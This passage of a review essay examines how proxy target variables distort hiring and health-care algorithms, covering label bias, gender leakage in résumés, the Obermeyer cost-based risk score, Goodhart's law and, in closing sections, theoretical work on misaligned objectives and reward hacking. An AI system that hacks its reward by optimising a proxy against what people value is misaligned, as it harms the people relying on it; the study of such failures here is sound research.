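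That required data on dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and they had little reason to start. The data scientists advised the company to collect more of this data. Meanwhile, everyone looked for something to predict with the data they had.

The data scientists turned to credit scores, which matter a great deal to dealers. CarCorp couldn't get exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, and it had approximate ranges for only about 10% of its leads. These ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped, so one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. The business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances of getting a loan. The team then defined a good lead as a person with a credit score above 500, which spared the data scientists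 most of the work of reconciling the ranges.

Even this didn't work, because too many people were in the 476–525 range, on both sides of the line, and the models separated them only slightly better than chance. Free tax data by postcode didn't help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it. Two months later the company halted the project.

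Each step replaced the target with something slightly easier to measure and seemed reasonable at the time, and nobody ever decided to abandon the original goal. But the first and last versions would have treated people very differently. Under the first, CarCorp would usually have matched someone with a credit score of 480 to the dealer most likely to lend to them. Under the last, it would have dropped that person, even if some dealers had lent to similar people before.

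Passi and Barocas don't think the first version was clearly fairer, and I think they are right. A model that matches people to dealers also learns the dealers' prejudices, whereas a credit-score rule might have sent customers to dealers who would otherwise have ignored them. It is more troubling that the team never discussed which version was fairer, and that data, cost and the form of the prediction task determined the choice instead.

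This was one failed project, so it might be unusual. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar habits when they interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. The interviewees mostly started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. One, asked about a university admissions model, suggested predicting whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that target. Others switched to a different outcome when the first was too hard to predict.

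Guerdan and colleagues also found that interviewees were often stricter about predictive performance than about whether the target captured the right concept, probably because no single number measures the latter. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

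None of these people worked in hiring, but the same habit would be worrying there. Recruiters shortlist from résumés, so a model given résumés should predict shortlisting more easily than job performance two years later. A team that insists on 0.7 could easily drop the performance target, keep the shortlisting one, and believe it had made a technical decision.

### Eighteen vendors and their clients

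Many employers buy their screening software, so either the seller or the buyer could choose the target. To find out which does, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined vendors' websites. They narrowed 322 recruitment technology companies down to 18 that clearly offered algorithmic assessments of applicants, such as questionnaires, games and analysed video interviews. In April 2019 they reviewed everything on each site, including white papers and webinars.

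Fifteen of the 18 vendors offered assessments that they built or adjusted for each client. Eight built them from data on the client's own past and current employees (pymetrics, for instance, used current employees as its examples of good workers). These vendors generally let the client decide what to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or retention. Two employers could therefore buy the same product and get different target variables. A vendor's claim that its product is unbiased is then hard to interpret, because the product has no fixed objective.

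Other vendors scored applicants on ready-made traits such as "grit" and combined the scores into a measure of fit. This approach doesn't depend on one client's records, but the vendor needs some other test to establish who has grit, and tests of the same trait don't fully agree.

Only seven vendors explicitly discussed adverse impact or legal compliance. Those that made concrete claims about removing bias all focused on equal selection rates and the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, argue that developers are mistaken to rely on the rule to comply with the law, because it isn't the legal definition of discrimination and courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. As with the "culture fit" tool, the rule also doesn't show whether the client picked a sensible outcome.

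Raghavan and colleagues caution that websites are limited evidence, since vendors may do more than they advertise and may have changed their practices since 2019. They are also fairly sympathetic to vendors, because many clients keep poor records of performance and no objective measure of a "good" employee exists. Human recruiters have the same problem, but they don't have to write down their answer.

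### Simulating the choice

Vendors and employers rarely publish their targets, so some researchers have simulated the choice. *Model Fairness is Constrained by Decision Making Strategy Design* (2023) compares two ways of deciding who should see a job advert. Company A wants clicks, so it shows the advert to people who resemble its previous applicants. Company B has performance measures for its previous hires and shows the advert to people it predicts will do well.

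In a simulated hiring pipeline, Company A's approach increased the bias between groups and lowered the performance of the people selected. High performers in the under-represented group did especially badly. Company B's approach changed neither bias nor performance, so it did not repair the existing imbalance. This result depends on how good the simulated performance measures are, and a real Company B with biased reviews might do worse.

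*Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025) introduces FairTargetSim, which lets users try the choice for themselves. The user plays an employer and creates two definitions of a good employee, each time setting sliders for how much five mental traits matter: memory, information-processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint.

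The program then takes real people's results on eleven cognitive tests and calculates a weighted average for each person under each definition. It draws 100 "good" employees at random from the top 15% and labels everyone else as not good. According to an earlier version of the paper, *FairTargetSim* (2024), higher scorers among the 100 count more, with weights falling in a straight line from 0.99 for the highest scorer to 0.01 for the lowest. The program trains one model on each set of labels and shows how the two models' selections differ by gender, age, education and nationality. Gala and colleagues report that the differences are often large.

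This kind of simulator is a good way to teach that the definition matters, but it can't show which definition is better. Nobody in the data has done the job, so there is no performance to compare the models with, and the sliders alone determine who counts as good. The simulator also leaves out much of what makes the choice hard in practice. It calculates the label from test scores that everyone has, so there are no selective labels, and no manager's prejudice can enter through a review. Real employers who use such tests usually identify certain current employees as good, for reasons that may not reduce to five sliders.

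Gala and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to real target variables. They suggest that firms load their own data, and leave it to future work to test whether using the tool changes how people build or choose hiring systems.

### Whether better data would matter more

Enough good data may not produce a good model when the label is a proxy, though many practitioners would say that it will and that all this attention to definitions is misplaced. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) challenges a respectable argument behind their view, which is that a developer might as well use all the available information because the algorithm will keep what improves its predictions and discard the rest.

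Suppose a firm uses tenure as a proxy for good work and adds home addresses to its data. Its predictions of tenure improve, because people with long commutes leave sooner. If some of the best workers live far away, its ranking of good workers gets worse, but its score on the held-out test still rises because the test measures tenure.

The label also determines how much data there is. A firm might have 10,000 past applicants, of whom it hired 500 and has reviewed 400. It would then have 10,000 labelled cases if the target is shortlisting, but only 400 if the target is the review score. A developer who prefers more data will choose to copy the recruiters. Collecting another 10,000 past decisions would give a more precise estimate of whom the firm used to hire, but it would not bring the past-hire scores of C and G closer to their predicted performance.

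The objection is right about some cases, because a carefully worded goal doesn't help much if nobody records anything close to it. CarCorp's team had a sensible target, dealers' decisions, but lost it for lack of data, and rewording "lead quality" would not have produced the missing approvals. But the team could ask dealers for their approvals only because it had already decided that approvals were the outcome it wanted. An employer who wants better data on "the best employees" also has to decide first which outcome it wants, since a year of careful sales records is little use to a firm that later decides it was looking for managers.

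## How errors in the label pass into the ranking

Suppose an employer uses review scores as its label, and its managers have for years rated women half a point lower than men who did the same work. Even if the developers leave sex out of the features, the model can still learn much of this gap, because a résumé usually reveals a good deal about the applicant's sex.

### From a biased label to a biased score

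Write the label of one past employee as

Y = Q − bW + noise

where Q is the quality of the person's work, W is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and b is the penalty, here 0.5. Squared loss pushes the score for a résumé X towards the average label of everyone with that résumé. The noise averages out, and the average of W is the share of those people who are women, P(W=1|X). The best prediction is therefore

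E[Y|X] = E[Q|X] − b × P(W=1|X)

So the penalty enters the score to the extent that the résumé reveals gender. If 95% of the people with a certain résumé are women, everyone with that résumé loses 0.475, including the few men. If 5% are women, everyone with it loses 0.025. If résumés revealed nothing about gender, all applicants would lose the same amount and the ranking would not change.

Suppose the developers delete the word "women's" and retrain the model, and the share of women drops from 95% to 85% as a result. The penalty falls from 0.475 to 0.425, so about nine-tenths of it remains.

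The derivation assumes that every woman lost the same b, that the other errors average zero for every kind of résumé, that the firm has labels for the whole range of people it wants to score, and that the model has enough data to reach the average. Real hiring data will usually violate all four assumptions to some degree. For instance, the selective labels problem violates the third.

The first assumption matters most for yes-or-no labels. Suppose recruiters wrongly rejected a fifth of the women they should have hired. The predicted chance of being hired then falls by 0.2 × P(W=1|X) × the chance that a woman with that résumé should have been hired, so the strongest women lose the most. If P(W=1|X) is 0.95, a woman whose chance should have been 0.8 loses 0.152, and one whose chance should have been 0.1 loses 0.019.

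This applies to Amazon's edits only if its labels contained a penalty against women, and nobody outside the company knows whether they did. If they did, making the models neutral to "women's" and two college names did not change b and lowered P(W=1|X) a little. The result also depends on how Amazon made the edit. Setting a word's weight to zero in a finished model leaves every other term's weight unchanged, including the weights of any verbs that men use more. If the word is deleted and the model retrained, some of the lost weight can shift to terms that tend to appear on the same résumés.

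In the résumés that researchers have studied, such terms carry only a small part of the information about gender, so the edits were probably not enough.

### Working out gender from the rest of the résumé

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, used 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms. They matched each man to a woman with the same level of degree, the same field, similar skills and about as much experience, so that a model couldn't rely on the different jobs men and women do. Then they removed names, email addresses, hobbies and a list of gendered words, including "womens".

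A language model trained on the remaining text distinguished men from women with an AUROC of 0.82. Removing the 100 most revealing remaining terms lowered this to 0.81, removing 10,000 lowered it to 0.72, and removing 40,000 lowered it to 0.54, which is close to guessing. These figures probably understate how much the text still revealed about gender, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the model after the later removals, and a retrained model could have learned to use substitutes.

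If there are equal numbers of men and women, and the evidence about gender forms two bell curves of equal width, a rough calculation shows that about 31% of the penalty b passes into the average gap between men's and women's scores at an AUROC of 0.82, and about 15% at 0.72. Deleting 10,000 terms would therefore roughly halve the penalty's effect on the gap.

Some of the revealing terms are obvious, such as "wellesley" (a women's college) and "ballet" for women, or "scout" and "forklift" for men. Others are stylistic, as women more often wrote "collaboratively" and men "aggressively". The verbs "executed" and "captured", which one of Dastin's sources remembered from Amazon's models, are not among the 20 verbs most predictive of men in this collection, so a list of gendered words made for one collection may not suit another.

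Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screening model to predict which applicants got a callback. They could lower the gender AUROC to about 0.7 without hurting this model, but lowering it further reduced the model's performance, and removing nearly all gender information made the model useless. They present this as a trade-off, but it may be milder than it looks because they measure performance by agreement with the recruiters. If the recruiters favoured men, the model lost some of its accuracy only because it became less able to copy them.

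Other kinds of document can also reveal gender. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) examined letters for applicants to an American medical residency programme. Models still identified the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy after names and pronouns were neutralised. When the researchers removed subtler cues and retrained the models, accuracy fell by at most 5.5% and remained better than chance. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that chatbots writing résumés in German leave traces of gender in their choice between formally neutral synonyms.

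The highest figures come from *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 language models inferred gender from anonymised résumés. Their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.911 to 0.980. But these résumés were artificial, and the researchers had deliberately given men stereotyped hobbies such as building custom PCs, and women ones such as baking pastries. The models relied mostly on hobbies and activities. Removing hobbies from the real IT résumés made almost no difference to a simple word-count model. The real résumés are the better guide to how much an employer's archive would reveal about gender.

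The formula multiplies the penalty by the leak, so a biased label does little harm to the ranking unless the features reveal gender. If the label is unbiased, those features pass on no penalty. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this kind of interaction on seven datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and medical images. Leaving the test data unchanged, they switched some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, varied how well the features revealed group membership, and removed some or all of the group from the training data.

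Underrepresentation mattered less than people usually claim, and biased labels combined with revealing features could do far more harm. None of the datasets concerned hiring decisions, so the finding can't settle what went wrong at Amazon. But it suggests that having mostly men's résumés in the data isn't always enough to explain why a model disadvantages women.

### Why held-out tests and more data miss the penalty

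The held-out labels contain the same b as the training labels. Suppose a developer uses them to compare the biased model with an ideal one that predicts quality, E[Q|X]. Suppose also that P(W=1|X) is 0.95 for half of the résumés and 0.05 for the other half. The ideal model's mean squared error is then higher by b² times the average of P(W=1|X)², which is 0.25 × 0.4525, or about 0.11, so the developer will reject the better model.

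Checking the results separately for men and women can mislead even more. Suppose men and women with the same résumé do equally good work. For a résumé with a P(W=1|X) of 0.95, the model subtracts 0.475, but the women's recorded scores are 0.5 too low. Against those scores, the model appears to overrate these women by 0.025, and by 0.075 after the developers delete "women's". In a fairness report based on these labels, the edit would appear to have made the model too generous to women.

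In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to the habit of calling recorded labels "ground truth". Researchers who compare human decisions with a model's predictions usually score both against those labels. But a person may be judging something broader, such as how well an applicant would do the job, while the model predicts supervisors' reviews. The person's score then falls whenever they disagree with the reviews, even for good reason.

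Some audits look for biased labels without a clean set for comparison, by checking for suspicious patterns in how the labels disagree with a model's predictions. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a study of medical images, this worked when the bias was moderate. It worked less well when the bias was complete, because the model learned the error and its predictions matched the biased labels. A small set of clean labels directly confirmed the bias.

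More data from the same source doesn't reduce the penalty either. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, averaging the labels of 100 people with similar résumés gives an estimate that is typically off by 0.1 because of noise. Averaging the labels of 10,000 people reduces this error to 0.01, but the penalty is still 0.475.

### Medical costs as a label for medical need

To measure an error like this, researchers need the model's scores, its label and a better record of what the label stands for. They seldom have all three in hiring. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had all three for a commercial product that American health systems were using on millions of patients.

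The product helps choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients whose risk scores were in the top 3% qualified automatically. For everyone above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patients' doctors to consider enrolling them. The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015.

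The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its developers had left race out of the inputs. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, so it was using cost as a proxy for need.

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

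The cause was a gap like b. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors, and doctors treating Black patients differently. Lack of insurance wasn't a reason, since everyone in the sample was insured. Leaving out race could not have prevented this, because the features included past costs, which presumably had the same gap.

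Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without the gap to see how many Black patients the gap kept out. They replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

People often quote the second figure as if it were what a better algorithm would achieve. It comes from swaps that used the patients' actual illnesses and went in only one direction, so a sicker white patient below the threshold never gained a place. The effect of changing the label is a separate result, and a smaller one. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest:

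| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, as the two lists did in the example of eight applicants. The models differ by only a few percentage points on the first three measures, so a developer could defend any model as accurate. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

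The cost label was reasonable in some ways. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted costs. An insurer that cared only about its spending might see no specification error. But the algorithm's stated purpose was to identify complex health needs, and the evidence on these programmes is that they prevent crises without reducing overall costs.

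Doctors, who had the final say on many patients, corrected very little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9%. An employer who relies on recruiters to catch a screening model's mistakes should find this discouraging, though the doctors also had to consider practical matters that the data did not record.

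Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Together they tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same features and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Part of this improvement is expected because the new label includes health, which the test also measures. Still, it shows that the old features contained enough information to find these patients once the label included health.

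### Cost-based tools since 2019

On the day the study came out, New York's insurance regulator and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum developed the product, Impact Pro. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes their demand that the company show Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The letter called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The state does not appear to have announced an outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues had described getting the revised label to hospitals as the aim, but it is unclear whether that ever happened.

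New York has since issued broader guidance, described in Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. In July 2024, the state told insurers to test such systems and to look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate effect on one group. But the guidance concerns underwriting and pricing, so it would not obviously cover a tool that selects patients for extra care.

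Researchers also continue to build models that predict cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) describes one for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers checked its cost predictions for bias by comparing predicted with actual costs in each racial group, a check that the algorithm from 2019 would have passed. They knew that records of health care use may not show a patient's need, and they tested the effect of removing race from the features. But the model's other target, visits to hospitals and emergency departments, is also a record of use.

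*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a technique that compares how readily a model learns each label for different groups. Using data from the 2019 study, the researchers found that 1,024 patients, 3% of the total, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. This is encouraging for anyone with a small sample, provided it includes alternative labels, which an employer that has recorded only hiring decisions does not have.

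### When extra predictors make the decisions worse

When the label is a proxy, extra features can make the ranking worse, as home addresses did for the firm that predicted tenure. The penalty formula gives the size of the effect in a simple case. Suppose the current features reveal nothing about gender, so that P(W=1|X) is 0.5 for everyone. The developer then adds hobbies, which are unrelated to quality but split the applicants into two equal groups, with P(W=1|X) at 0.95 in one and 0.05 in the other. The variance of P(W=1|X) rises from 0 to 0.2025. The mean squared error in predicting the label falls by b² × 0.2025, or about 0.05, and the mean squared error in predicting quality rises by the same amount.

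*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives a general theorem about two models trained on the same proxy, one using features X and the other using X plus additional information Z. The smaller model predicts the true outcome better if, among people with the same X, higher predictions from the larger model tend to go with lower values of the true outcome. When the larger model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people with the same X, Z is related to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions, or is related to the proxy but not to the true outcome.

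The same feature can predict less of the true outcome but more of its proxy. The paper's example uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes there to collect the same number of arrests. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will still rate that person as the higher risk, because the police are more likely to arrest them again.

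The same thing can happen with staff. If two salespeople have the same past ratings but one works for a stricter manager, that one is probably better at the job. A model trained to predict next year's rating will score that person lower if its inputs identify the manager, because the manager will be just as strict next year.

Part of the test can't be run on ordinary data, because a developer can calculate how Z relates to the proxy but usually has no record of the true outcome. The researchers illustrated this with data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one American county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later crimes. The model without neighbourhood did better when they assumed that, among people of the same age and with the same past arrests, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again. When they assumed those people were sufficiently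 more likely to offend again, the model with neighbourhood did better. Someone therefore has to know, or guess, how the labels were produced.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also tests the idea on a synthetic version of the health data from the 2019 study, which includes a measure of need. Both models predicted future costs, one from 150 predictors and the other from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also enrolled more Black patients. This result is useful to an organisation that has no better label, because it can still drop features that predict the proxy for the wrong reasons.

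A smaller model is not always better. If the proxy equals the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to the features, the paper proves that extra predictors do no harm on average and can help. An employer whose reviews are merely erratic should therefore use whatever relevant information it has. Extra predictors can do harm when the errors follow a pattern that the features can predict.

### When the labels are correct and the target is still wrong

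Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that even perfect labels would not make a firm safe, because decision makers often want to predict something that never happens and so has no label.

Tal's main example is a project from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. A neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.86. Another program, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read, including one linking asthma to a lower risk of death. Doctors knew this was because they treated pneumonia patients with asthma much more aggressively, often sending them straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the predictions would have given these patients low priority and put them in danger.

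The death counts were correct, but the model predicted who would die given the care patients actually received. The doctors needed to know who would be at risk if everyone received the same care. Tal calls this mismatch "target specification bias" and distinguishes it from using a different kind of proxy, such as cost in place of illness. More records from the same hospital would not reveal the bias, because doctors there would still give asthmatics special treatment. Choosing another label or running a standard fairness test would not reveal it either.

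Tal's remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The second is officially defined by reference to a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, and no real clock contains one. Metrologists therefore use theory and side experiments to estimate how far each clock departs from the definition, and they report the remaining uncertainty. On this view, developers should state which circumstances they want to hold equal, investigate how the real data differ from that ideal, and report accuracy against the intended target instead of the labels.

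The asthma problem also arises in hiring. Suppose a firm gives a personal mentor to every recruit without a degree, and these recruits earn good reviews. A model trained on those reviews will learn that applicants without degrees are a safe choice, even if every review is accurate. If the firm then cuts the mentoring because its new recruits look strong, the predictions will fail. The same problem affects Q in the formula, because how well someone works depends partly on their manager, customers and training. Before estimating Q, the employer has to decide which of these to treat as equal for everyone.

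Tal is probably right that better labels alone can't remove this error, but how much it matters will vary. In the health-cost case, the far larger problem seems to have been an ordinary bad proxy, which a new label mostly fixed. The doctors in Tal's example could not ethically withhold intensive care from asthmatics to get cleaner data, but an employer can assign sales territories or mentors by lottery for a year and then compare people who worked under similar conditions.

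## What happens when candidates are selected hard on a proxy

One of Dastin's sources said that people at Amazon wanted to feed the tool 100 résumés and hire the top five. This means selecting the top 5% of candidates on a score that is a proxy for how well they would do the job. Selecting this hard on a proxy causes problems even when the proxy isn't biased against anyone.

### The top five of a hundred

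Let M be an applicant's proxy score and G, the goal, be how good an employee they would be. Suppose both follow bell curves, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with correlation r. Applicants with score m then have an average G of r × m. If r is 0.5, applicants who score two standard deviations above average will on average be only one standard deviation better than average at the job.

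The employer takes the fraction a with the highest scores, which puts the cut-off at some score z. Write φ(m) for the height of the bell curve at m. To find the mean score of the people selected, multiply each score above z by the share of applicants who have it, add these up, and divide by a. The slope of φ at m is −m × φ(m), so the sum (strictly, the integral of m × φ(m) from z upwards) comes to φ(z). Therefore

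mean proxy score of those selected = φ(z)/a

mean goal of those selected = r × φ(z)/a

With r = 0.5 this gives:

| Selected | Cut-off z | Mean proxy score | Mean goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 0.84 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Top 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 1.03 |
| Top 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

(These figures are for a very large pool. For exactly five out of 100 they are slightly lower, about 2.02 and 1.01.)

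The hires fall short of their scores, and the shortfall grows from 0.70 to 1.03 as the employer moves from selecting the top 20% to the top 5%. But the hires also get better, so an employer who notices only the shortfall might wrongly conclude that selecting less hard would help.

Individual results vary widely around these averages. Of the people in the top 5% by score, only about a quarter are also in the top 5% by the goal, and about one in eight would be worse at the job than the average applicant.

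A correlation of 0.5 is a plausible guess for a written application. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimated a correlation of 0.55 between freelance programmers' ability and how closely they tailored their applications to the job, before language models could do the tailoring for them. Amazon's tool may have been far worse. If its results were almost random, r was close to 0, and its top five candidates would have been about as good as five picked at random, however many résumés it ranked.

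Hard selection also magnifies small differences between groups. Suppose women's scores have the same spread as men's but are 0.15 standard deviations lower on average. With a cut-off that admits 20% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.80, which just passes the four-fifths rule. If the employer only shortens the shortlist, so that the cut-off admits 5% of men, the ratio falls to 0.73.

### When harder selection makes the hires worse

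Raising the cut-off removes the applicants who scored just above the old one. If they were better on average than those who remain, average quality falls. This can't happen in the bell-curve example while r is positive, because expected quality rises in a straight line with the score. It can happen if expected quality falls at the highest scores.

Suppose a program counts how many terms from the job advert appear in each résumé. Out of 100 applicants, five have pasted in the whole advert. They get the five highest scores, and their average quality is 0, the same as the pool's. The next 15 really have the experience the advert asks for and average 1.2. The top 20 then average

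(5 × 0 + 15 × 1.2) / 20 = 0.9

and the top five average 0. An employer who cuts the list from 20 to five loses everything the program had gained. Yet the score is informative across most of the pool, since the other 80 applicants average −0.225, so a check of its overall accuracy might look quite good.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how common very large errors are. When that tail is long, the highest scores can be mostly error. Depending on the tail, pushing the measure too far may be useless for the goal or harmful to it. Résumé software could easily make such errors, for example by reading the year 2019 as 2,019 years of experience. One such mistake among 100 résumés would hardly affect an employer who interviews 20 people,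 but an employer who interviews only the top scorer could end up seeing only the misread candidate.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These failures are usually called examples of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in data tends to break down once people use it to control outcomes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The hiring examples in this section are invented.

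| Variant | How proxy and goal come apart | In hiring | Possible when a model only ranks a fixed pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores reflect luck as well as merit | The top five are good, but less good than their scores | Yes, with any imperfect proxy |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones | The résumés with the most matching terms are copies of the advert | Yes |
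| Causal | The decision maker acts on the proxy, and the goal does not follow | A firm notices that its best staff hold a certificate and pays everyone to get one | No, the firm has to change something |
| Adversarial | Other people, with aims of their own, respond to the measure | Applicants learn what the screening rewards | No, the applicants have to respond |

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant unavoidable. They model the proxy as the goal plus noise (M = G + noise), which matches the bell-curve example if the noise has three times the variance of the goal. The correlation that justified selecting on the score is weaker among the candidates selected. It is 0.5 in the whole pool but only 0.21 among the top 5% by score, so the score is a poor guide to which of the five finalists is best.

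*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of this list, objects that regressional effects don't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection has some force for an employer, who should keep using the scores if hires are half as exceptional as their scores, but should stop if the top scorers are frauds.

The regressional problem also has a fairly simple remedy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone and suggests using Bayesian reasoning instead. Here, that means shrinking each score towards the average according to how reliable it is. Shrinking changes the employer's expectations, but it can change the ranking only if some scores are more reliable than others. For example, an applicant who scores 2.0 on a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 with the goal has an expected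 goal score of 1.0, which is lower than the 1.2 expected for an applicant who scores 1.5 on a proxy with a correlation of 0.8.

Extremal effects are harder to correct because they often come without warning. The firm has few past cases at the extreme, and those may not resemble the new ones.

### A proxy that leaves out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system whose objective leaves out some of what a person cares about. The person cares about L qualities of the world, and more of each is better, but the objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one quality only by lowering another. The system keeps improving its objective for as long as it can.

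Their example is a content recommendation website whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the system raises these two equally while the other two fall equally. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. The system keeps going because its objective can still increase. It ends with 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for diversity and well-being, a total of 14.1, which is lower than the starting total.

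Their main theorem gives conditions under which such losses have no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quality must be able to fall very low. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. When both hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective for long enough pushes the person's welfare below any given level. A cleverer system doesn't prevent this, because the result holds for every method of optimisation that gets that far.

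A résumé classifier doesn't meet these assumptions. If high scorers in the pool tend to lack an omitted quality such as patience, the classifier may pick people who lack it, but it can't make anyone less patient. At worst the employer hires the five least suitable applicants, which is bad but limited.

The theorem applies better to the applicants. Someone with ten free hours can spend them practising the job or polishing a résumé, and if employers score only the résumé, practice is the quality the score omits. The losses are still limited, because nobody can practise for less than zero hours.

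Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two fixes. If the system can hold constant every quality the objective omits, each gain on the objective is a real gain. Otherwise, people can keep revising the objective, each time naming the qualities that matter most to them then. This works if the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. An employer can do something similar by reviewing its criteria after each round of hiring, though it may take a year to find out how the last round went.

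### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask what a proxy would have to be like for optimisation never to backfire. They work in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. J₁(π) is its expected true reward and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

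J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, the proxy prefers the policy that is really worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since it never rewards a worse result more than a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic alone more than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

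If the robot may choose among all policies, including ones that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. So unless the two sets of weights rank all policies alike, or one of them gives every policy the same score, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Limiting the choice to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent this.

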